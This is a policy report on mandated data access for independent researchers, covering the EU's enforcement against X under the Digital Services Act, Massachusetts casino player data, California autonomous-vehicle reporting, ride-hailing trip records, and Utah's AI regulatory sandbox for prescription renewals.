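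X repeatedly rejected applications because of how it interpreted the word "solely". The law lets researchers use the data solely for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU, which are broad harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. X took this to mean that a project must be directly and exclusively about those risks. The Commission took it to limit what researchers do with the data, not how wide a project may be. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American who studies attempts to manipulate voters by collecting posts about elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have refused because much of the data was not about the EU, but on the Commission's reading, comparing the countries can help explain the risk to EU elections.

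The strict reading also affected researchers whom X accepted. A company that decides on applications can narrow the research without refusing anyone. One accepted researcher told the Commission they had written a deliberately cautious proposal that X could not reject. X still asked three times for confirmation that the project would study election misinformation, not misinformation in general.

X turned down two applicants because they worked outside the EU, one of them after four months of questions. It asked applicants for details of their organisations' board members, shareholders and indirect funders, none of which the law requires. X had sued researchers who criticised it, and two interviewees feared that it was using the application form to find out who funded research in the field. It usually rejected applicants with a standard email saying that nobody would read their reply.

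X's terms of service also banned scraping without its written consent. The Commission found that a platform may not impose such a ban on researchers who qualify under paragraph 12. It reasoned in part that some research cannot be done through X's API. To learn how a recommendation system works, for example, a researcher may need to feed it particular signals and record what it then shows.

X argued that the rules were too unclear to enforce until the Commission adopted the detailed regulation that Article 40 calls for. It also said that caution in the meantime protected users from people who might pose as researchers and pass data to businesses or hostile governments. That danger is real, but it does not explain refusing an applicant because of their address. Marsh and Seiling add that X kept confusing Article 40's paragraphs on public and non-public data. The regulation the Commission eventually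 adopted dealt with non-public data.

X also objected that allowing scraping would lose it money, because developers might scrape data they would otherwise buy. The Commission answered that X could let qualified researchers scrape and keep blocking everyone else. X's objection to the evidence on refusals was stronger, because the Commission had analysed only four refusals in depth and had picked ones that looked badly reasoned. That sample can't show how often X wrongly refused researchers, but the findings on fees, location and scraping don't depend on it.

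### The fine and the challenge to it

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. It imposed €45 million for misleading "verified" badges, €35 million for an inadequate archive of advertisements and €40 million for obstructing researchers. The penalty for obstructing researchers was a third of the total, slightly more than the 30% that Marsh and Seiling give.

This fine is strong enforcement compared with the FDA's record, since the FDA has never fined anyone for failing to report trial results. But the breach had lasted at least 27 months, so the fine comes to about €1.5 million a month. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for each infringement, and the European Commission called the fines it imposed a relatively small proportion of turnover. It treated the novelty of the law as a mitigating factor, so later fines could be larger.

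The Commission also ordered X to draw up an action plan. X had to stop rejecting people for their location or lack of affiliation, give researchers free use of its API without undue delay, let them ask for larger quotas and lift the contractual ban on scraping. According to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, X had 90 working days to submit the plan. A board of national regulators then had a month to comment and the Commission another month to decide.

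The Commission approved X's plan on 15 July 2026, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported. StartupCafe's *UE aprobă planul de măsuri al platformei X (fosta Twitter)* (2026), which relies on Reuters, confirms that the plan covers researchers' access. The approval came more than two and a half years after paragraph 12 began to apply to X, and X still had to carry out the plan. If X does not fully carry it out, the Commission can impose further daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

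X is challenging the fine in court. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States will join the challenge. Until the court rules, X can cover the fine with a financial guarantee instead of paying it. If the Commission loses, the ruling could also undo its findings on fees, location and scraping, which researchers now cite against other platforms.

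The House Republicans who published the decision presented it as censorship and described the data as coveted internal information. Marsh and Seiling point out that the dispute was about public posts that X would sell to anyone for $5,000 a month.

### Approval rates on other platforms

X seems to be unusually restrictive. The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a project of the Weizenbaum Institute and the European New School of Digital Studies, asks researchers to report what happened to their applications. Its coordinator, Seiling, and a colleague, Sophia Graf, presented results in March 2026. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) summarises their talk, reporting that X had rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok had approved about three quarters.

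These rates come only from researchers who chose to report. Researchers who were refused data have more reason to report than those who received it, so the project may overstate refusals. X made this objection to an earlier report based on the same tracker. It added that the report omitted its sample size and the number of applications to each platform, and did not consider the quality of the applications.

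The criticism is fair, and three quarters is not a precise figure for either company. But a tendency to report refusals would affect both companies' rates, so it does not easily explain the large gap between them. X's own figure of 4.7% was also lower than anything the tracker suggests, although it is nearly two years older. Platforms now have to tell the EU how many requests they receive and approve, which should eventually give more accurate rates.

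A platform that approves most researchers' applications may still give them little data they can use. Seiling and Graf said that researchers had repeatedly compared the platforms' official data with what they could scrape, and had found the official data incomplete and unreliable.

### How to apply for non-public data

The detailed rules for paragraph 4 are in a delegated act, a regulation that the Commission makes under powers in the main law. This act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (European Commission, 2025), sets up an online portal for applications. The coordinator in the platform's home country decides on each application. Researchers can apply to it directly or go through the coordinator in their own country, which gives a first opinion.

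Applicants must meet seven criteria. Four cover affiliation, commercial independence, funding and free publication. A civil society group that does scientific research can count as a research organisation. The other three require applicants to show that they can keep the data secure and confidential, that they need the data for the period requested and are asking for no more than the research justifies, and that the research concerns systemic risks in the EU or how the platform addresses them.

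The coordinator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", a legal demand that states which data to provide, by what date and under what conditions. The researchers may receive the data directly or have to work in a secure environment, whose operator must record who uses it and provide enough computing power for the project.

The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, and the coordinator has 15 days to answer. If the company claims to lack the data, the coordinator considers whether the gap is permanent. If the company claims a risk to security or confidential information, the coordinator considers how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already address the risk.

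A company that disagrees with the coordinator's decision can propose mediation within five working days, at its own expense. The coordinator may decline, but if it accepts, the two sides have 20 working days from the proposal to choose a mediator and begin, and at most 40 more to finish. If they fail to agree, the coordinator's decision stands.

These periods total 145 working days and 30 calendar days. An application that went through every stage would take nearly eight months, not counting public holidays or any extra time the coordinator gave itself.

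The company can also go to court at any point. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's briefing for clients, advises that a platform which thinks a researcher is entitled to no data may have to appeal as soon as the reasoned request arrives, because Irish law sets tight time limits. Matheson expects case law to develop quickly. A platform could well challenge the first approval in court before sharing any data.

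Once access begins, the company must supply the documents needed to understand the data, such as codebooks, and must not restrict standard analytical tools unless the request allows it. Coimisiún na Meán tells researchers that they may not show the data to peer reviewers or use it for a second project. Adding a colleague to the team later requires a new application, and a study that compares several platforms requires a separate application for each.

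### No approvals by September 2026

The portal opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026 coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The next day, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) quoted a Commission official as saying that no researcher had access yet, but that national regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start.

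Four months later, coordinators had still not approved any of the applications, according to Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Bruns (2026) reports her statement, from a conference keynote in Hamburg on 16 September, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. No approval appears to have become public since. One should be easy to notice, because the coordinator has to publish an overview of every reasoned request on the portal.

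By the date of Weller's talk, 80 working days had passed even for an application filed on 19 May. All 49 applicants should therefore have received a refusal or a notice of delay, unless they had withdrawn. Weller said coordinators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before considering approval, so delay is probably common.

One article is almost certainly mistaken in saying that AlgorithmWatch has already received vetted access. AlgorithmWatch itself says it requested data, and the statements from the Commission official in May and Weller in September rule out an approval before then.

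The delay has several possible causes. The Irish regulator handles most of the platforms. Matheson considers the decisions unusually hard because they involve many parties and several laws besides the DSA, and because the regulator must keep supervising researchers after granting access. Ireland's guidance for applicants also came late. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported its publication on 20 February 2026, almost four months after the portal opened.

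### A rejected request for TikTok data

One team received its rejection the day before that report. Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don't succeed* describes what happened to their application, which they had submitted on the day the portal opened. The team was two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, and two of them had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work.

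The team wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden payments to influencers and political live streams on TikTok seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage. That December, the Commission had opened an investigation of TikTok over election risks. The team planned to measure how people made money from political content, how openly they did so, and how TikTok and its users applied the platform's rules.

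The team used the process for requesting non-public data to ask for some public material, such as posts with particular hashtags, because TikTok's research API did not reliably supply it. They also asked for data that TikTok does not make public, including posts that users had reported, records of videos shared outside the platform, and internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

They applied through the Dutch coordinator, and the Irish one replied on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. The application had failed five of the seven criteria:

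- **Affiliation.** All three worked at universities, but their proof was not in an official language of the Irish authority. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* states that the regulator will assess documents only in English or Irish.
- **Commercial independence.** They had not explained it in enough detail.
- **Security and confidentiality.** They had used the kind of data plan that had won them research grants, and the regulator did not find it sufficient.
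- **Necessity.** They had not justified the data and the time periods they asked for.
- **Publication.** They had not explained well enough what they would publish, given the need to protect personal data.

The two remaining criteria are funding and the purpose of the research, so the regulator seems to have accepted that payments for political content on TikTok were a proper subject for research under the law. The team failed on its paperwork, some of which it could have corrected in a day. An early check for missing or untranslated documents would have saved both sides months.

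Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, which academics judge, but it was a request for a legal decision that someone could challenge in court. They had also expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Irish coordinator decides under Irish law, and the Dutch coordinator's opinion does not bind it. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, though few researchers know whom to contact.

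They also admit that they applied too early, before the guidance existed, and partly to test the system. They warn others that weak applications take up space in a long queue. But this team was better prepared than most, because its members had helped work out how Article 40 should operate. They still failed five criteria, so the requirements were not clear enough when the portal opened.

They do not want the standard lowered much, because they think research on threats to elections and fundamental rights uses some of the most sensitive data there is, and citizens would be right to expect strict safeguards. They are less sure that academics will find the effort worthwhile, because journals and universities reward results that others can check, and nobody outside the research team is allowed to see the data.

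### The dispute over what "data" means

While the Commission was drafting the delegated act, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. They wanted researchers to be accountable for any mishandling. According to Bruns, Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell data. This is a good reply for public posts, as the prices in the X case show. It is weaker for a record of everything a person has watched, where the case for vetting researchers is much stronger.

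Researchers asked for historical and real-time data, automated access, and the results of experiments in which platforms show different versions of a feature to different users. The final act lists such experiments among the data that researchers may request.

But neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that companies can exploit this gap. A floating signifier, a term from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, is a word so open in meaning that rival groups can each define it to suit themselves. Annabell studied the legal texts, the platforms' data catalogues, and ten consultation submissions to the Commission covering 15 of the 25 designated services.

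Amazon and Booking.com argued that "data" should mean only raw, quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. If each company could choose its own definition, researchers might get raw figures from one and only summaries from another.

Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data, for example by building software to record events they do not already record. The law gives this some support, since a company may ask for a change to a request if it does not have the data. Building new systems for each research project could also be expensive. But a company that never has to record anything new can keep researchers from studying a harm by not measuring it.

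The definition matters most for non-statistical research. The Dutch team asked TikTok for its internal guidelines on enforcing its rules, which are documents, not a dataset. TikTok could have withheld them under the definition that Amazon and Booking.com proposed, even if the regulator had approved everything else. The delegated act's examples are broader and include records of changes to moderation systems, but they are only examples.

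Platforms began publishing their data catalogues in November 2025. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly link to datasets and APIs they already offered, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu list mainly numerical measures. Zalando, an online fashion shop, had the widest range, including experiments and moderation documents, so a fuller catalogue is possible.

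## What happens when an operating licence carries the data condition?

A company that loses its licence has to close, so a licence gives a regulator more power over it than the EU has over X. Massachusetts has the closest precedent for using that power to get data to researchers. Its casino law dates from November 2011, but researchers could not apply for the casinos' records until July 2026, although there is no sign that any casino refused to supply them. California's permits for driverless cars, and the licences that New York and Chicago require of ride-hailing companies, produced data much sooner.

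### What the casinos must supply

Regular casino customers usually have a loyalty card, which they put into a slot machine or show at a table to earn points towards meals and hotel rooms. The card lets the casino record what they play and how much they bet. Section 97 of the Massachusetts General Court's *An Act Establishing Expanded Gaming in the Commonwealth* requires casinos to give the state gaming commission this "customer tracking data", whether it comes from loyalty programmes, online gambling transactions or any other information system.

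The commission must then hire a nonprofit research body to build a system that automatically removes players' names, street addresses, bank details and the last four digits of their postcodes. The system keeps each player's age, gender and region, how often, how long and how fast they play, and how much they bet. A research facility makes these data available to "qualified researchers", a term that Section 97 does not define. The researchers may use the data to study how addiction develops, find ways to reduce harm, or build systems that detect high-risk gambling and intervene.

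The system also removes the name of each game and its manufacturer, to protect companies' intellectual property, but keeps technical features such as the share of stakes that a machine pays back over time and its volatility, which is roughly whether it pays many small prizes or a few large ones. A researcher might therefore find that people lose control more often on highly volatile machines, but could not name the machines. That finding may be enough for the state to act. Mark Gottlieb, who directs the Public Health Advocacy Institute at Northeastern University, told New England Public Media's Karen Brown that if players used a machine in ways "inconsistent with responsible play", the state could order changes to the features that caused the problem.

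Removing names makes it harder to tell when the same person plays at several casinos. Someone who loses $300 a week at each of three casinos looks like three moderate gamblers unless the records can be joined. In *MGC posts Request for Information for Casino Player Data Anonymization and Linkage*, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked for software that could anonymise the data at the casino, transmit them securely and still link them across operators. One way to do this is for every casino to turn a given customer's details into the same code before deleting the details.

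Until 2026, researchers in Massachusetts had to rely mostly on surveys. In 2013, before any casino had opened, they contacted 10,000 residents for a study that New England Public Media's *Research on gambling problems was central to Massachusetts' casino law* (2023) calls a landmark. A 2024 University of Massachusetts report, also based on surveys, concluded that problem gambling had not become significantly more common since the casinos opened. But people forget their losses or don't want to admit them, and a casino's records contain the actual bets. Those records still leave out anyone who plays without a card, and they cannot show whether a player borrowed the money.

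### Nearly fifteen years

In 2014, the commission voted to postpone the project until all the casinos were running. Its research director, Mark Vander Linden, later said this was because of "concerns about competitive disadvantage amongst competitors", according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Long-stalled gambling data project moves forward*. The three casinos opened in 2015, 2018 and 2019.

The commission says it began work in 2016. Vixio's *Massachusetts Regulator Hit With Lawsuit Over Delays In Player Data Collection* (2024) reports that this work involved designing a framework for collecting and storing the data, writing a data dictionary and privacy policies, and refining an agreement on how researchers could use the data. In June 2020 the commission opened an online library of other gambling datasets, which Massachusetts Gaming Commission (2020) said would give researchers better access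 to its growing collection. The library could not include the casinos' player records, because the commission had not collected any. Work on those records intensified in mid-2023, and the request for information about software followed in September 2024.

A month later the Public Health Advocacy Institute sued the commission, asking for a mandamus order, which compels a public body to carry out a legal duty. The Public Health Advocacy Institute (2024) said in its statement on the lawsuit that the commission had yet to collect "a single piece of data from any licensee". In 2025 the commission hired the University of Massachusetts to store and anonymise the data, and began collecting them from the casinos. The researchers' portal opened on 10 July 2026. On 23 July the institute announced that it and the commission had jointly asked the court to dismiss the case, as Pempus (2026) reported in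 *Lawsuit Secures Researcher Access To MA Casino Data*.

Gottlieb says the delay would have been much shorter if the state had made casinos agree to provide the data in a usable format before it gave them a licence. The commission says it worked diligently from the start on a complex system. Its chair, Jordan Maynard, also argued in 2024 that the legislature had deliberately given it time, because Section 97 sets no deadline. The legislature did set deadlines elsewhere in the act, such as April 2012 for the commission's review of the laws on charity raffles and bazaars.

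These accounts are compatible, because the commission could have worked on the project since 2016 and still collected nothing until 2025. But its explanation does not cover the whole delay. Its reason for waiting ended when the third casino opened in 2019, and one commissioner, Brad Hill, estimated the disruption from the pandemic at two to three years. That leaves about three years unexplained.

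Gottlieb's remedy of fixing the format in advance would probably have saved some of that time. The casinos could have designed their systems around the format from the beginning, and the commission would have had more bargaining power over companies still competing for a licence. But the commission would still have needed a secure place to keep the data, which Commissioner Eileen O'Brien described as a particular challenge.

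The lawsuit's contribution is harder to judge. The commission had already asked for information about software, and Vander Linden expected to announce a partner by December 2024. But the institute said in October 2024 that it had been pressing the commission for two years, so its campaign began before the work picked up in 2023. The lawsuit must at least have made it awkward to put the project aside again. It ended without a judgment, so nobody knows whether the court would have ordered the commission to act.

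### Who has used the portal

No published study appears to have used the portal's data yet, which is unsurprising after five months because researchers have to apply for access, analyse the data and pass peer review. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Casino Player Data Application* invites proposals for the three purposes in the act and includes a short version of the data dictionary. The commission's latest research summary, which Tupikova (2026) describes in *Massachusetts Research Summary Urges Gambling Advertising Curbs*, covers six studies from the financial year that ended on 30 June, ten days before the portal opened.

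The commission may pay for one of the first studies itself. *Fiscal Year 2027 (FY27) Budget Recommendations* (Serpa, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2026) proposed $150,000 for a "Section 97 Study", and the commissioners unanimously approved the budget on 1 July, according to minutes in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2026). The study may be about the data system rather than gambling, because the budget memo also refers to research on "Section 97 implementation". Another $178,000 goes to data storage at the University of Massachusetts, including the older library of datasets.

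These are small sums for the industry. Together, the casinos pay at least $5 million a year into a public health fund that supports the commission's research office. They won $2.06 billion from players in 2025, so the levy is about 0.25% of their winnings. But a levy does not guarantee that the state will spend the money on research. New England Public Media found in 2023 that the research budget had been falling while gambling expanded. The office's total budget rose 19% to $7.9 million for the 2027 financial year, but about 40% of that goes to a single programme of services for players.

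Section 97 does not cover sports betting, which began in Massachusetts in 2023. Betting companies won $865 million there in 2025, more than 40% of what the casinos won. Their records would also be more complete than the casinos' records, because people who bet by phone use an account, while casino customers can play without using a loyalty card. Scanlon's *Amendment #27 to H4743* proposed applying the duty to sports betting companies in almost the same words as Section 97, and a pending bill, the Bettor Health Act, would now do so. If it passes, the commission will again have to get data from companies that already have their licences.

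### Driverless cars in California

California has required data from driverless-car companies since it began issuing test permits in 2014. Permit holders had to report collisions and, once a year, the miles they had driven and every disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the self-driving system fails and switches off, or when the test driver takes over for safety. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) posted the reports on its website, so researchers did not have to apply for them.

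The collision reports have been useful. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a paper in *Accident Analysis & Prevention*, which found that 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. One possible reason is that the cars brake when the driver behind does not expect it. In 2023 the federal road-safety agency investigated Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after complaints about hard braking, and closed the case the next year after Cruise recalled its software.

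The Assembly's briefing uses the 58% figure to explain a new rule. Since April 2026, the DMV's regulations have required companies testing driverless cars to report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. An event counts if the car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour). The report must give the location and the kind of object the car braked for, as classified by its software. Collision reports alone could not show how often cars brake hard without being hit.

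The disengagement reports were much less useful, although journalists regularly used them to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement. A company could improve its score by testing on empty roads, or by telling its drivers to take over less readily, which would make the tests more dangerous. The definition of a disengagement was also open to interpretation. Apple's report for 2018 averaged about one disengagement per mile. But during the year Apple began counting only those it considered "important", and by that count it had 28 in 56,135 miles, or one in about 2,000. *Autonomous Vehicles' Disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) studied the reports from 2014 to 2017 and found the data fragmented and the rules flawed.

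California's DMV has abolished disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction has stopped the system from driving reliably. The DMV adopted this measure after lobbying from "stakeholders" who wanted to avoid burdensome reporting. The new measure is better in principle, but the company will usually decide whether a takeover was precautionary or necessary.

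The old rules also had a strange gap, because they required collision and disengagement reports from companies testing cars but not from those with a permit to deploy them commercially. Companies still had to report deployed cars' crashes under a federal rule, and they sent the DMV crash data anyway. But the DMV learned about stalled cars, which sometimes blocked streets for hours, from social media and news reports. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and left Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road.

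Companies with either kind of permit must now report crashes, system failures, miles driven and every time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it. Reports of these stops must state how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the change as improving transparency, but it lists only what companies must tell the DMV and does not promise to publish it. If the department does not publish the new reports, researchers will lose a poor source of data and get no replacement.

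California has shown that it will take away a permit. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The state's DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding it. Withholding evidence seems to have helped destroy the company, though the case also involved a serious injury.

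The DMV has taken action of this kind against only one other company, Pony.ai, also after a crash. Until 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which is too severe a penalty for a late report. When Cruise cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the department settled for Cruise voluntarily halving its fleet. It can now restrict how many cars a company runs, and where and when they run. It can also act against a company that fails to answer a request for information.

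### Ride-hailing in New York and Chicago

New York has suspended licences solely because a company withheld data. In January 2015 its Taxi and Limousine Commission suspended five of Uber's six bases, the licensed offices that dispatch its cars, because Uber would not hand over trip records. Uber supplied them soon afterwards. Its drivers could still get work through other bases, so the penalty hurt the company without leaving passengers stranded.

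Since 2019, a company that dispatches at least 10,000 trips a day in New York has needed a high-volume licence. For each trip, it reports the times and places of pick-up and drop-off, the distance, the fare and the driver's pay. The commission publishes the records online every month, with city zones instead of addresses, because people had identified passengers in an earlier release of taxi records.

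The commission has also used the companies' data to change the rules. It hired the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich to study drivers' earnings. In *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-Based Drivers* (2018), they estimated that a proposed minimum of $17.22 an hour after expenses would raise pay for 85% of drivers, by an average of 22.5%. The city adopted the minimum that December. Parrott and Reich count as independent researchers because they worked for the regulator, not the companies, but others could not check the confidential records they had access to.

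Chicago requires similar records and has published them since 2019. It rounds times to the nearest 15 minutes and fares to the nearest $2.50, and does not reveal which company provided each trip. *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (Pandey and Caliskan, 2021) used 100 million of these trips to study how the companies' software sets prices. It found higher fares in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents and in poorer ones. The differences were about 0.3 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call small.

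Nobody outside the companies could have measured this without the city's records, but the records do not show why it happens. The software may charge more where fewer drivers are available, for instance, and the data do not include drivers who were waiting nearby. Because Chicago hides the companies' names, the study also cannot show whether Uber and Lyft price trips differently. As with the slot machines in Massachusetts, protecting the companies limited what researchers could learn.

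### Why Massachusetts took so much longer

Some of the difference comes from how sensitive the data are. A report that a car hit a lamp post contains little personal information, and New York and Chicago could make trip records safer to publish by making times and places less precise. A gambler's full betting history is far more sensitive, and making it less precise would remove much of what researchers need. Massachusetts therefore had to build a system for anonymising the data and choosing who could use them, which would have taken time however the law was worded.

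But the law also made the task harder. Section 97 lists the kinds of information to keep and leaves the format open, whereas New York tells ride-hailing companies which fields to file. Section 97 also does not name the organisation that will receive the data, so the commission had to find one, and it did not sign a contract until 2025. In California and New York, the regulator receives the data itself.

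The regulators also had different incentives. The DMV uses collision reports to decide whether a company's cars are safe to stay on the road, and New York uses trip records to enforce its rules on drivers' pay. Each would want the data even if no researcher asked for them. The Massachusetts commission could license and inspect casinos for years without knowing how individual customers gambled, so it lost little by waiting.

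One advantage of Section 97 is that it binds the commission as well as the casinos. If it had only required casinos to supply data on request, the commission could have declined to ask without breaching any duty that the Public Health Advocacy Institute could enforce in court. A deadline would have strengthened the institute's case and let it sue much earlier than 2024.

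## What happens when an exemption is granted in return for data?

Sometimes an old rule forbids a new product that the rule's writers did not foresee. A government can exempt the company selling the product for a limited time and ask for data in return, which should help the government decide whether the rule is still needed. Officials often call this a regulatory sandbox. Utah runs one for AI and calls each deal a regulatory mitigation agreement.

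Companies choose whether to ask for an exemption, so a sandbox covers only a few volunteers, whereas licensing covers every casino. Utah has signed at least seven agreements. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists the first two, with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers, and Dentacor, whose system helps diagnose dental conditions.

An exemption is also temporary. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), an agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The company has no property right in the agreement, and the office can end it at any time and for any reason, whereas a regulator usually has to prove wrongdoing to revoke a licence. A company with an exemption may also be able to withdraw, as Doctronic can.

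| | Rule set aside | Data owed | Who receives them | Access for outside academics | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Only licensed professionals may authorise prescriptions | Monthly figures, sample cases, complaints and known harms | State AI office | No right of access | The agreement and summary results |
| FDA's TEMPO pilot | Devices need authorisation before sale | Performance in real use | FDA | None announced | Apparently no results yet |
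| Federal exemption for Nuro's delivery vehicle | Some design standards, such as mirrors | Reports on how the vehicles operate | Federal road-safety agency | Apparently no right of access | The decision and its terms |
| Medicare cover for heart defibrillators, 2005–2018 | Medicare's usual standard of evidence | A record of each patient | A registry that a cardiologists' society came to run | Yes, on application | Many journal articles |

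### Utah and Doctronic

In an agreement signed in October 2025, Utah's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI system renew prescriptions, or against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. The system can renew a drug only if it is on an approved list and a clinician has already prescribed it to the patient. Patients keep the right to sue. If the exemption ended, Doctronic would have to stop these renewals in Utah. It could still run its free health chatbot and sell $39 video visits with doctors, which the Utah Department of Commerce left outside the agreement.

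The service began in January 2026. About three months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status update, said that the office and the company had agreed to adjust the scope of the data. Doctronic would report core safety measures first, and economic and public health outcomes later, including effects on particular groups of patients. As a result, the office had no robust evidence of benefits. Starting with safety makes sense, but a regulator and a company can quietly loosen the terms of a private agreement, while the Massachusetts gaming commission could not have dropped a category of data from Section 97 without going back to the legislature.

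Outside researchers also worried about who would check the data. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, found no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings. The state then published five months of results in May, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has begun an independent review.

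Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal for 72 and passed the other 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information on the rest. They thought about nine of the 28 referrals were overcautious. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small.

The results also include a higher figure, 97%, for recommended renewals that either the first doctor or a second one found appropriate. Because one approval was enough, asking for a second opinion could only raise this figure. It would have been more informative to have two doctors review every case, including those the first had approved, and report how often both agreed with the AI. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, officials say that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring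 about the AI's judgement, but it doesn't show whether patients stayed well.

The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents at the three-month mark, but doctors were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so an AI error would have had to get past a doctor to hurt anyone. The numbers were too small to rule out rare harms in any case. Under the original terms, the AI could move towards sending renewals directly to pharmacies after 250 prescriptions. If each renewal has a probability *p* of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in 250 is

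(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰,

which is still 5% when *p* is 1.2%. A perfect record over 250 prescriptions is therefore compatible with a serious error in about one renewal in 80. The state later tightened this condition, so that each group of medicines must reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the office must still approve the move.

The people best placed to interpret the data were not involved at first. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the pilot. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, was overseeing the pilot. Since the letter, the state has set up a joint working group with the medical board and named an advisory group of clinicians and academics, including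 Michelle Mello of Stanford, who had criticised the pilot in *JAMA Health Forum*.

The state has also published some of its reasoning. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to consult a patient's existing health records before renewing a prescription. It compares the information available in the pilot with what doctors usually have when they renew prescriptions. This is the right comparison for evaluating a rule, because ordinary renewals go wrong too and the AI should be judged by whether it does worse.

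Utah has gone further towards opening the records in two newer pilots, one of Nolla Health's AI, which diagnoses and treats mild acne, and one of Expect Fitness's, which provides physical therapy. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in these pilots must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and auditing firms and "academic health organizations" review de-identified logs of the AI's decisions to verify the companies' claims. These reviewers can be independent of the company, but they answer the state's questions, and the office does not describe any way for academics with other questions to apply.

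### Medical devices before authorisation

Companies normally need FDA authorisation to sell a digital device for treating a disease. Under a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), the FDA may choose not to enforce this requirement, or its rules for experimental devices, while a manufacturer collects and shares data on how its device performs. The pilot covers devices for conditions such as diabetes, chronic pain and depression. It applies only to care under ACCESS, a Medicare payment programme expected to start on 5 July 2026, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot*.

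The FDA expects exempted manufacturers to apply eventually for ordinary authorisation, using the data they collected in the pilot. This gives them a strong reason to collect data carefully, but also a reason to prefer data that will support their application. In *Access Unlocked Part 2*, Manatt expects the data to inform the FDA about each device's benefits and risks. The FDA also wants to learn whether it can safely enforce its rules according to risk, which is closer to Utah's purpose.

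Patients must be told that the device is in an FDA pilot and consent to the agency receiving certain data, according to Hogan Lovells, a law firm. That consent might not cover sharing the records with a university. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* pointed out that the privacy and data-sharing arrangements were still unsettled when the FDA announced the pilot. Medicare plans to publish outcomes under ACCESS, adjusted for how ill the patients were. But those figures will reflect all the care patients receive, so they may be of little use for judging a particular device.

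### Vehicles without mirrors

US safety standards assume that a car has a human driver. The federal road-safety agency can exempt a manufacturer from these standards for up to two years at a time, usually for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. In February 2020 it gave Nuro the first exemption for a driverless vehicle, the R2, which carried groceries and had no room for people. Nuro could leave out the mirrors and windscreen. In return, it had to report to the agency on how the vehicles operated and consult the communities where it used them.

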